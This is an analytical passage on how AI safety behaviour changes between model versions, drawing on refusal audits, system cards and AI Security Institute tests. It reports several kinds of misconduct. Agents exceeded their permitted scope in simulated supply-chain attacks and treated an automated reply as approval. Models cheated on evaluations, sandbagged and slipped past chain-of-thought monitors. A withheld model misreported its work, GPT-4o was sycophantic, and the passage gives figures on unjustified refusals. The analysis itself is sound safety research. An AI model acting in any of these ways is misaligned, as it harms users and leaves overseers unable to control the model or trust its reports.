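Llama 3.1 was therefore much less prone to false refusal than Llama 2 here, but somewhat more prone on ToxiGen. Both results can be correct. A request to rate an insult from the viewpoint of a Black or transgender person contains more that could trigger a refusal from a cautious model than a harmless statement does, and Llama 2 seems to have been particularly sensitive to these triggers. The researchers also detected refusals differently. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues searched for openings such as "I cannot" or "as an AI", so they would have counted a response that began with a disclaimer and then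 gave a rating as a refusal. A language-model judge could have labeled the same response as compliance.

The persona results are hard to reconcile with a general claim that behavior is stable within model families. Among the six Llama models, the share of refusals to rate offensiveness ranged from 0.1% to 87.4%. That spread is about three times the gap between the Llama average (33%) and the Qwen average (4%). Stability on ToxiGen is therefore weak evidence of stability on a related task.

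Gemma, Google's open-weight family, changed in the opposite direction, and its regression was narrow. Gemma 2 9B refused 13.18% of the offensiveness prompts with a persona and 0.03% of those without one. An auditor who tested only without personas would have missed the regression.

Llama 3.1's improvement on false refusals could reflect better judgment about which requests are harmful, or a greater willingness to answer any request, including harmful ones. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues did not include harmful requests, so their results can't be used to tell which explanation is right. Al Hasan and Biswas measured low harmful compliance in Llama 3.1 on ToxiGen, which makes better judgment more plausible.

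Al Hasan and Biswas attribute the resemblance within families to post-training objectives rather than architecture or size. This would fit the view that safety resides in the recipe and tests, since a developer that keeps its objectives can produce similar behavior in new weights. But models in a family also share a developer and probably much of their training data, and the audit did not vary these separately. Al Hasan and Biswas add that they cannot tell from their data whether the stability will last, because developers may change their objectives.

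### Attacks outside the permitted scope

The audits so far examine what a model writes in answer to a single prompt. Newer models also act as agents, running commands, using websites and working for hours toward a goal. On September 28, 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a comparison of how three OpenAI models behave as agents. It had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, along with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

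AISI recorded how often the models exceeded the permitted scope of a simulated security test and completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that others rely on. Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). No live systems were involved. The first two percentages match 14 and 3 runs out of 48. If those were the actual counts, a difference this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

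AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which would normally block this activity, so a low rate could not be attributed to them. Astra's behavior depended on its weights, its instructions and the tools AISI provided. The result is therefore evidence about the model itself, but it doesn't show how often such an attack would get past OpenAI's full set of safeguards.

The instructions explain only some of the behavior. After AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. Astra also often asked for permission first, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgment, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Most operators would want a model to ask first,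 so Astra was arguably better than Sol in this respect. A supervisor who said no might have prevented some of the attacks.

An earlier AISI finding concerns safeguards more broadly and points toward improvement. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* gives the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. That time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement, although the testers could still bypass every system in some way. This result concerns resistance to deliberate misuse, and a model can become much harder to misuse while becoming more likely to exceed its instructions unprompted. The release also does not separate trained refusals from other protections, so the improvement could have come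 from either.

### Capability and disposition

An attack appears in AISI's percentages only if the model completed it. The rate is therefore a product of two quantities:

P(completed attack) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

The first factor reflects disposition (what the model tends to do), and the second reflects capability. Suppose Sol and Astra both attempted an attack in a third of their runs. If Astra succeeded in 88% of its attempts and Sol in 19%, their completion rates would be almost exactly what AISI reported, 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for Sol. Astra would then be better than Sol at exceeding its scope, but no more inclined to do so.

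The gap in capability is large. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) covers a later AISI experiment with a simulated company network with no planted attack route. Astra gained control of the target systems in every completed run, and Sol failed every time. AISI had assigned the task, so the result measures skill rather than obedience. It makes the capability explanation of the supply-chain result quite credible.

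Some evidence suggests that disposition changed as well. AISI reported a higher rate of unsanctioned activity in general, including the use of fake identities to deceive developers. Sol could presumably have created a fake identity too, so skill is a less convincing explanation for that part of the difference. The clearest test would be to compare how often each model started an attack, whether or not it completed it.

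AISI did count attempts in an earlier study, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026. It defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly disallowed action as a shortcut to a goal. The models had to find a hidden sequence of characters in a simulated computer system. An automated monitor read each model's full record of reasoning and actions and flagged attempts to break the rules. AISI checked the monitor against cheating that people had identified, and described the resulting rates as lower bounds.

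Every model that AISI analyzed sometimes tried to cheat, but more capable models did not try more often. AISI concluded that the specifics of training, including alignment training, substantially shape this behavior. If that is right, a developer can make a model more or less likely to cheat from one release to the next.

Counting attempts doesn't entirely remove the influence of capability, because a model that can solve a task honestly has less reason to look for a shortcut. In one case AISI had misconfigured a task so that no model could solve it, and the model under test was so persistent that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. Weaker models can solve fewer tasks, so they may have more occasions to cheat, which could hide a growing tendency to cheat among stronger models. It would help to compare attempts separately on tasks that both versions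 can solve and tasks that neither can.

Asking the models does not reliably settle the matter. AISI found that they did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and described those attempts as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

This distinction matters for the claim that safety must be established again with each update. Suppose the capability explanation is correct and Astra inherited Sol's disposition unchanged. Then the behavior carried over to the new weights, contrary to proposition (b), but became several times more dangerous because Astra succeeded more often. The developer would still need a new assessment, as proposition (c) states, because a tendency that was tolerable in a model that usually failed may not be tolerable in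 one that usually succeeds.

### Averages and the situations behind them

OpenAI's own tests gave the opposite ranking. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope. In a simulation of internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol across 54,218 tasks.

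These results conflict less than they appear to, because they come from different kinds of tasks. Serious flags were rare for both models, at about 0.06% and 0.13% of tasks, because most coding work offers little reason to attack anything. AISI instead used a security exercise in which the models were supposed to attack, and tested whether they stayed within the permitted scope. An average over ordinary tasks gives such situations almost no weight. Astra could therefore be safer than Sol in ordinary work and still be more likely to exceed its scope when asked to break into something.

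Socket notes that Astra had fewer flags overall in the coding simulation, but more for searching for credentials such as passwords and access keys. Al Hasan and Biswas found similar unevenness within a single model, Llama 3.1 8B, which refused 8.61% of benign ToxiGen prompts overall but 16.32% of those that mentioned Jewish people.

Models' ability to recognize tests also complicates any comparison of recent releases. AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation of its result, because Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs that its environment was not real. OpenAI acknowledged a similar limit on its own evaluations. The direction of the error is unclear, since a model that recognizes a test might behave better because it expects to be watched, or worse because it expects no real harm to follow. If a newer model recognizes tests more often than an older one, scores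 could change between versions even if behavior in real use did not.

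## Developers' published comparisons of each release with the last

Developers can test their own models in ways that outside auditors usually can't, for example with every external filter switched off. They publish some of the results with each release, in documents that OpenAI calls system cards and Google DeepMind calls model cards. These cards usually compare the new model's safety with its predecessor's, and they are the most regular record of how safety changes between versions. Both companies have admitted regressions in them.

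The developer chooses the tests, grades the answers and decides what to publish, which makes these comparisons weaker evidence. Fortune reported that at least one AI governance expert had criticized Google's six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro for its "meager" information on safety evaluations. An admitted regression is better evidence than an advertised gain, because a developer has little reason to invent a regression.

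### How a card scores a model

OpenAI's main safety table comes from its Production Benchmarks, a set of conversations that represent challenging examples from real use. OpenAI uses graders to check each response against its content policies. The score is the share of responses with no disallowed content, so a score of 0.926 means 7.4% of responses failed.

OpenAI built this set of conversations around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, because recent models had little room left to improve on its older tests. It warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic, so a failure rate of 7.4% doesn't mean that ordinary users get a disallowed answer once in every 14 conversations.

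Choosing prompts this way also tends to favor newer models. A test built from an old model's mistakes covers many of that model's weak points but few of those a later model will acquire. OpenAI similarly acknowledges in the card for GPT-6 Astra that it expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to score lower on a jailbreak test because the prompts came from attackers tasked with defeating earlier models. A decline on such a test is therefore more surprising than a gain of the same size.

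OpenAI runs the Production Benchmarks for Astra without system-level safeguards, so a change in the score can't come from a new classifier. This makes the scores useful for finding out where safety resides, though a change can still come from the prompts, the grader or the policy, all of which OpenAI says change over time. Mistakes can also affect scores. On September 22, 2026, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the original run.

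### GPT-5.3 Instant, category by category

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) is a good example because it covers three successive versions in the same eight categories. Each cell in the table gives the score, then the failure rate.

| Category | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent illicit behavior | 0.656 (34.4%) | 0.832 (16.8%) | 0.921 (7.9%) |
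| Violent illicit behavior | 0.962 (3.8%) | 0.965 (3.5%) | 0.926 (7.4%) |
| Self-harm | 0.874 (12.6%) | 0.923 (7.7%) | 0.895 (10.5%) |
| Sexual content | 0.930 (7.0%) | 0.926 (7.4%) | 0.866 (13.4%) |
| Graphic violence | 0.889 (11.1%) | 0.852 (14.8%) | 0.781 (21.9%) |
| Hate | 0.959 (4.1%) | 0.851 (14.9%) | 0.868 (13.2%) |
| Extremism | 1.000 (0%) | 0.979 (2.1%) | 0.981 (1.9%) |
| Biology | 1.000 (0%) | 1.000 (0%) | 1.000 (0%) |

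The changes differed by category. Failures on nonviolent illicit behavior fell by more than three quarters over the two updates. On self-harm, GPT-5.2 improved, and GPT-5.3 then lost more than half of that improvement. The failure rate on sexual content hardly changed with GPT-5.2 but nearly doubled with GPT-5.3. On hateful content, GPT-5.2 did worse than its predecessor, and GPT-5.3 recovered little of the loss.

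OpenAI says that GPT-5.3 Instant performs, on average, better than GPT-5.1 and worse than GPT-5.2. A plain average of the eight scores instead puts GPT-5.3 last at 0.905, behind GPT-5.2 at 0.916 and GPT-5.1 at 0.909. OpenAI presumably gave the categories unequal weight, perhaps according to the number of conversations in each. The ranking depends heavily on the scores for nonviolent illicit behavior. In the other seven categories, the average failure rate rises with each update, from 5.5% to 7.2% to 9.8%.

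OpenAI acknowledges regressions on sexual content and self-harm. It says that the declines on graphic violence and violent illicit behavior have low statistical significance, although the graphic violence score fell by 7.1 points, more than the scores for sexual content (6.0) or self-harm (2.8). This could be true if the graphic violence test set is much smaller, because results from small samples vary more by chance. But OpenAI published neither sample sizes nor error ranges in this card, so outsiders can't check. Failures on violent illicit behavior doubled, which may be a real regression even though OpenAI's data are too thin to rule out chance.

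I would be more skeptical of OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.3 is on par with or better than previous launches in all remaining categories.

 The failure rate for hateful content is 13.2%, against 4.1% for GPT-5.1.

OpenAI measured responses about self-harm in three ways: the fixed conversations, a dynamic test, and trials with real users. In the dynamic test, a simulated user reacts to what the model writes, and the score is the share of the model's messages that comply with policy. That score fell from 0.920 to 0.911 on self-harm, while the score for emotional reliance (unhealthy dependence on the chatbot) rose from 0.952 to 0.992. In the trials with real users, however, OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, and it promised to investigate the disparity. All three results could be right if the model stayed the same in common conversations and got worse in rare, difficult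 ones, which matter a great deal for self-harm.

For sexual content, OpenAI pointed to system-level safeguards in ChatGPT. It therefore released weights that it knew were worse in this area and relied on those safeguards to limit the harm. This is a sensible use of outer layers, but it also shows the limits of the view that safety resides in them, since they had to make up for a regression in the weights. OpenAI mentions these safeguards only for ChatGPT, so companies that use the model through the API may not have had the same protection.

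The card's health results also include a larger change than the average shows. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations, the overall score fell from 55.4% to 54.1%. GPT-5.3 was better at asking for missing information (up 4.4 points) but 10.1 points worse on a measure of when to seek context before referring someone for care. OpenAI's PDF describes this weakness as "poorer emergency-triage behavior". The web version mentions only the part about seeking context.

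### Baselines that move

GPT-5.1 Instant scores 0.656 on nonviolent illicit behavior in the March 2026 card. Less than four months earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported a score of 0.853. The failure rate for a model with the same name more than doubled, from 14.7% to 34.4%.

OpenAI takes its comparison scores from the latest versions of older models and says that they may differ "slightly" from the scores at launch, but GPT-5.1's two scores differ by almost 20 points. If the model itself got worse, ChatGPT users experienced a bigger regression under an unchanged name than any in the table above. It is more likely that OpenAI changed the test, since the two cards divide harmful content into different categories and the model's score for hate rose from 0.897 to 0.959. Either way, a reader who compared GPT-5.1's score from the old card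 with GPT-5.3's score from the new one would calculate an improvement of 6.8 points instead of 26.5.

The choice of predecessor matters as much as the choice of test. The GPT-5.1 system card compares GPT-5.1 Instant with two snapshots of GPT-5 Instant, from August 15 and October 3, 2025. The table shows some of the scores converted to failure rates.

| Test | GPT-5 Instant, August | GPT-5 Instant, October | GPT-5.1 Instant |
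|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 74.9% | 5.6% | 11.7% |
| Emotional reliance | 31.2% | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| Sexual content | 21.8% | 4.9% | 8.3% |
| Violent content | 17.1% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| Known jailbreaks | 31.7% | 15.0% | 2.4% |

GPT-5.1 Instant is better than the August snapshot on every line but worse than the October snapshot on the first four. OpenAI reports both comparisons and describes the declines since October as slight. The declines are fairly small in points, but the failure rate doubled on mental health and nearly quadrupled on emotional reliance.

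These figures bear on proposition (b), that safe behavior does not pass to new weights unless the developer trains it in again. On the four tests with declines, GPT-5.1 kept between 80% and 91% of the improvement that GPT-5 Instant had made between August and October. OpenAI calls GPT-5.1 the next iteration of GPT-5, but doesn't say whether it continued training from the October weights, in which case most of the safe behavior passed to the new weights, or reproduced that behavior by repeating the training that had led to the gain.

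OpenAI also reported regressions in GPT-5.1 Thinking, the version that reasons at greater length. Its failure rate rose from 18.5% to 25.3% on harassment, from 11.7% to 16.1% on hate, and from 9.4% to 10.5% on sexual content. OpenAI called these "light regressions". The failure rate on sexual content involving minors rose more than the rate on sexual content in general, from 4.7% to 9.9%, but OpenAI did not discuss it separately. Failures on self-harm prompts with images rose from 2.4% to 6.4%, and OpenAI said it was working on improvements.

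OpenAI's measurements from real use sometimes disagreed with its offline tests. GPT-5.1 Thinking did worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance offline but better with real users, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in the latter result. On mental health, GPT-5.1 Instant did worse offline and slightly better online, though with low confidence. OpenAI explains that the offline conversations are typically very long and contain undesired replies from past models in earlier turns. The offline tests therefore partly measure whether a model can recover from its predecessors' mistakes, a situation that few real users create.

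### Plus and minus signs in Google's cards

In Google's tables, a plus sign marks a regression for content safety, where the number is the change in the rate of policy violations, but an improvement for tone. Google publishes only the changes, not the underlying rates. An increase of 8.7 points could be a rise from 1% to 9.7% or from 30% to 38.7%, so readers cannot calculate whether violations doubled. OpenAI's scores do allow that calculation.

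Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) compares two versions of that model with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The April 2025 preview had more violations than 2.0 Flash, by 4.1 points on text and 9.6 points on prompts with images. For the later general release, the increases over 2.0 Flash were 8.7 and 12.9 points, so violations rose again between the two versions, though Google called both Gemini 2.5 Flash.

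Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on the whole family, nevertheless describes the models as maintaining "robust Safety metrics" while improving dramatically on helpfulness and tone. As evidence, Google reports that its staff reviewed the losses by hand and found that they were overwhelmingly either false positives or not egregious. It also reports that evaluators outside the development team, using prompts withheld from the developers, found content safety similar to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

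The independent evaluation is a good reason to doubt that safety collapsed. The manual review is harder to interpret because Google does not say how many losses were false positives and how many were real but minor. If most were false positives, the automated test is a poor measure of violations, and its reported gains are equally doubtful. Google repeats the statement about false positives in successive model cards but describes no similar check on apparent improvements.

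Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) reports such improvements over Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google then published *Gemini 3.5 Flash* in May 2026, *Gemini 3.6 Flash* in July, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* in August and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* in September, each with a comparison to the model before it. The table gives all changes in percentage points, and a positive change is an improvement only in the tone column.

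| New model | Text violations | Non-English violations | Image violations | Tone | Unjustified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −3.1 | +0.1 | −2.3 | +3.8 | −10.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −3.9 | −2.6 | 0 | +8.9 | +0.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | −1.35 | −5.45 | 0 | −3.31 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.17 | −0.48 | 0 | −0.47 | +0.84 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.4 | +5.4 | 0 | +0.2 | +1.1 |

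Gemini 3.6 Flash reduced non-English violations by 5.45 points, and Gemini 3.8 Flash increased them by 5.4. The two model cards came out six weeks apart, according to the dates in Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*. Google wrote that Gemini 3.6 Flash "outperforms" its predecessor on multilingual safety but that Gemini 3.8 Flash "regressed slightly", although the changes were almost the same size. Violations in the main text test fell slightly with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

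Comparing each model only with the last one can also hide a slow trend. Unjustified refusals rose in four consecutive releases, by about 3 points in total, and Google described them as low each time. That total is only rough, because Google revises its tests and warns against comparing results across model cards. Retesting the same older model at every release would show whether the increases add up.

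Other scores barely changed. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports changes of no more than 0.33 points on any safety or tone measure relative to Gemini 3 Pro. The rate of image violations did not change in four consecutive Flash updates. This is evidence that average safety can stay nearly the same after an update, at least when the developer bases the new model on the old one, as Google says it did in these cases. The evidence would be stronger with the underlying rates. If a model already had almost no image violations, its successors had little room to improve, and a reported change of zero would mean only that they had not become noticeably worse.

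Google measures content safety at every release, but it carries some other assessments over from earlier models. It did not repeat its full set of dangerous-capability tests for Gemini 3.8 Flash, because it found no meaningful new capabilities compared with Gemini 3.7 Flash and relied on that model's results.

### Astra's less revealing reasoning

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all of its production safety tests, and that a decline on hateful image prompts was not statistically significant. The regression it does admit is in monitorability, the degree to which automated monitors can detect misbehavior by reading the chain of thought that Astra, like other reasoning models, writes before it answers. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI as describing a "substantial decrease" compared with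 previous models.

According to OpenAI, Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. It emphasizes that most of this evidence comes from tests in which it told the model to evade monitors, which is different from the model doing so unprompted.

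In this kind of regression, new weights weaken a safeguard that stayed in place. A table of harmful answers does not show the weakening.

It also complicates the finding that Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol in simulated coding tasks. Astra may have misbehaved less, or it may have written less that a monitor could recognize as misbehavior. A test based on actions avoids some of this ambiguity. OpenAI's launch page for Astra describes a new evaluation in which models face difficult or impossible tasks. Without production safeguards, Sol went beyond its authorized targets in 48% of cases and Astra in none.

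That is a very large improvement, but the UK institute's later test of Astra suggests it may not extend to other situations. On September 9, six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

### The withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, less than four weeks after it began releasing Astra, OpenAI said that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorization, or on how it reported its work to users. It had improved on "laziness", roughly a tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult.

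Press accounts went further. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* describes the model as more deceptive than its predecessor and cites reports that it failed to tell people about actions it had or had not taken. The quoted parts of Jain's statement do not mention deception. The difference matters because a model can misreport its work through carelessness, while "deceptive" suggests something more systematic.

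Jain's statement also doesn't establish whether GPT-6.1 was a regression. A model can fall short of OpenAI's standard without being worse than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI may have raised that standard after its agents' break-ins over the summer. The quoted statement directly compares the two models only on laziness, where it says GPT-6.1 improved. The claim that GPT-6.1 was worse than its predecessor comes from the press reports, which give no scores.

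Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness "even when it hits friction". This trade-off could arise in training, because a reward signal that favors finishing tasks despite obstacles may also favor getting around obstacles that someone put there on purpose. For example, an agent that lacks permission to open a file might look for another way in instead of stopping to ask.

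Experts quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* generally welcomed the decision but wanted more information. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance program at Oxford, noted that OpenAI had not publicly defined what it meant by scope and authorization. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed would not necessarily fix the underlying problem. His warning would apply to GPT-6.1 if OpenAI trained it further and released it after it passed the same tests.

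The case also suggests that the cards are a biased sample, because developers publish them for models they have decided to release. Updates with the worst regressions may never appear in one. The published tables can show that regressions got through testing, but they probably understate how often retraining produces them.

### Deliberate loosening and accidental regression

A common defense of lower safety scores is that the developer meant to make the model less restrictive. Google makes this argument for Gemini 2.5 Flash, saying that new models are more willing to engage with prompts that earlier ones "may have incorrectly refused". The model's score for following instructions while remaining safe rose by 33.5 points. The genuine losses in safety were mostly in creative work such as historical fiction, where a novelist writing a villain would probably consider the change an improvement.

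The argument has some force, but Google was counting violations of its own policies. If it had decided that such passages were acceptable, it could have changed the policy or the grader so that they no longer counted. The same applies to OpenAI, whose score covers only content that its policies disallow. A decline on a test like this reflects either a grading error or output that the developer's written rules still classify as unwanted.

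A developer can reduce over-refusal without making a model less safe. Gemini 3 Flash had 10.4 points fewer unjustified refusals than Gemini 2.5 Flash and also fewer violations on text and images. OpenAI reports that Astra handled both harmful and harmless requests better than GPT-5.6. The newer models were also more capable, so these results don't show that Google could have achieved the same with Gemini 2.5 Flash. But a developer can't justify a decline in safety merely by pointing out that the new model refuses less.

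OpenAI wanted GPT-5.3 Instant to produce fewer unnecessary dead ends and caveats, and training toward that goal could plausibly have made it more willing to write sexual content. But OpenAI called the result a regression and said it was still improving its safeguards, so it did not want this outcome. The card reports no over-refusal score, so readers can't tell how users benefited. The model also improved substantially on nonviolent illicit behavior, which is hard to explain if training made it more permissive in general.

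This seems best described as an accepted tradeoff, because OpenAI found the regression before release and decided the model was still worth releasing. Such cases support proposition (b) more than deliberate loosening does, because the developer wanted to keep the behavior and lost some of it anyway. They support it less than an unnoticed regression does, because OpenAI might have been able to restore the behavior with more training but chose not to wait.

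The non-English regression in Gemini 3.8 Flash is the hardest to explain as deliberate. Google had no obvious reason to want more violations in other languages, and unjustified refusals rose in the same update, when loosening the model's restrictions should have reduced them.

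## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and its withdrawal

Most of the regressions in the developers' tables amounted to a few points on a difficult test, and few users can have noticed them, but the April 2025 update to GPT-4o drew complaints almost at once. It changed ChatGPT's default model when 500 million people used the product each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI withdrew the update and described in two reports how it had trained, tested and approved it. Because OpenAI put an older set of weights back into service, the withdrawal also comes close to being an experiment, which most updates do not provide.

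### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Its staff watched usage data and user feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model wasn't behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the quickest remedy available. On Monday, April 28, they began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

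In the best-known example of the behavior, which Willison (2025) called his favorite, a Reddit user told GPT-4o about a joke business that would sell excrement on sticks. The model called the idea "absolutely brilliant" and "performance art disguised as a gag gift", and, by the user's account, recommended spending $30,000 on it. Other replies were more dangerous. VentureBeat (2025) cited a user who pretended to have paranoid delusions and received praise for clarity and self-trust. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* describes reassuring replies to people who said they had stopped taking their medication.

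Users shared these conversations because they were striking, so they show what the model could write but not how often it wrote such things. But OpenAI itself acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update was a regression by OpenAI's standards, since its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. But according to VentureBeat, Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behavior, said in a public Q&A after the rollback that some people had liked the outgoing, emoji-filled personality, particularly for brainstorming and design.

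### Why training favored flattery

In its first report, OpenAI explained only that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In a second report three days later, it explained that the update had combined several changes meant, among other things, to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

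One of the changes in the update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a frank one, and a model trained on their ratings can learn to agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

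OpenAI didn't publish the weighting of its signals, but a toy example with invented numbers can illustrate the mechanism. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan, and the model can give either a frank answer or a flattering one. The primary signal scores the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. User feedback scores the frank answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If feedback carries a share *w* of the total weight and the primary signal carries the rest, the total scores are

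frank: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w

flattering: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

The flattering answer scores higher when 0.5 + 0.4*w* is greater than 0.8 − 0.4*w*, which is true when the weight *w* exceeds 0.375.

| Weight on user feedback | Frank answer | Flattering answer | Training favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.62 | Frank |
| 35% | 0.66 | 0.64 | Frank |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.66 | Flattering |
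| 50% | 0.60 | 0.70 | Flattering |

Suppose that the old recipe gave feedback 30% of the weight, and that engineers are considering two improvements that would each raise this share by 5 points. Either improvement alone raises the share to 35%, where the frank answer still scores higher, but both together raise it to 40%, where the flattering answer scores higher. Engineers who tested the improvements separately would miss the problem. They wouldn't see it in the total reward either, because the higher-scoring answer gets 0.66 at both 35% and 40%.

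Real training is less abrupt than this. Reinforcement learning shifts probabilities gradually, and the weight on feedback at which flattery is favored differs from prompt to prompt, so raising that weight would favor flattery on a growing share of prompts.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not report retraining the model without the feedback signal, which would have tested the explanation directly. It also didn't explain how memory or fresher data could weaken a reward signal. It said only that it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases and had no evidence of a broad increase. However, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) supports the main point of OpenAI's explanation. This New York Times investigation, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that the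 company's teams traced the fault to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked.

User feedback is probably not the only source of sycophancy in a model like GPT-4o. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in families of open models. Social sycophancy, such as validating people who were in the wrong, generally increased most during supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Results were more mixed for regressive sycophancy, where a model abandons a correct answer to agree with the user. The base models already did this often, and the fine-tuned versions did it less than the base models in all three families. In the SmolLM3 family, however, fine-tuning raised the rate from 24.5% at the preceding checkpoint to 53.4%.

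This doesn't contradict OpenAI's explanation. Both versions of GPT-4o presumably went through supervised fine-tuning, so that stage can't account for the difference between them unless OpenAI also changed the examples. It is a reason to expect the older version was somewhat sycophantic too.

### Why the review did not stop the release

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of capability and personality, had experts talk with the model, ran safety evaluations, and gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares their reactions with those of people using the old version. OpenAI did not measure sycophancy in any of the tests it used to decide whether a model could launch. The safety evaluations mostly covered harm by malicious users and the model's answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.

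OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, including emotional reliance, but had not yet made their work part of the release process. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its competitor Anthropic had already developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

The A/B test favored the update, which OpenAI called HH internally. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. But OpenAI's A/B tests rely on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, much the same kind of evidence it had just added to training. In the toy example, an A/B test would measure only user feedback, where flattery wins by 0.9 to 0.4 whatever the weighting. A good result from such a test confirms that training has made the model more pleasing, but the developer can't tell from it whether the model has become too pleasing.

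Expert testing was the only part of the process that picked up the problem, and accounts differ on how clearly the testers identified it. According to OpenAI, some testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing three employees, wrote that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

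The difference affects what OpenAI needed to fix. If the testers had only a vague unease, OpenAI mainly lacked a measurement. If they had named the problem, OpenAI had the right warning but gave more weight to the numbers. Both accounts could be accurate, since a discussion among colleagues might never have become a formal objection. In either case, OpenAI released the update because of the favorable user data, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

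OpenAI said it would now let problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, sometimes invite volunteers to try a model early, and publish the known limitations of even minor updates. It hadn't announced the April update in advance because it had expected the change to be fairly subtle.

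The commitment to act on qualitative evidence is probably the most important of these. A sycophancy test would have caught this failure, but the next one may be something OpenAI doesn't yet measure, and in April the testers' impressions were the only warning it had.

### Separating the weights from the prompt

OpenAI reported "more balanced" responses after the rollback. This favors the view that safety resides in the weights, because a rollback should change little if safety resides in the surrounding layers. But OpenAI also adjusted the system prompt of the version that stayed in service, as it disclosed in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

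| Period | Weights | System prompt | Reported behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 25 to 27 | New version | Original | Markedly sycophantic |
| Late April 27 until the rollback | New version | Patched | Better, according to OpenAI |
| After the rollback | Older version | Adjusted | More balanced, according to OpenAI |

The most useful comparison would be between the new version with the patched prompt and the older version with the adjusted one. If the two prompts were the same, any difference in behavior must have come from the weights. OpenAI published no measurements of either combination, so the only evidence that the weights caused the regression is OpenAI's general description and that the complaints were about the new version.

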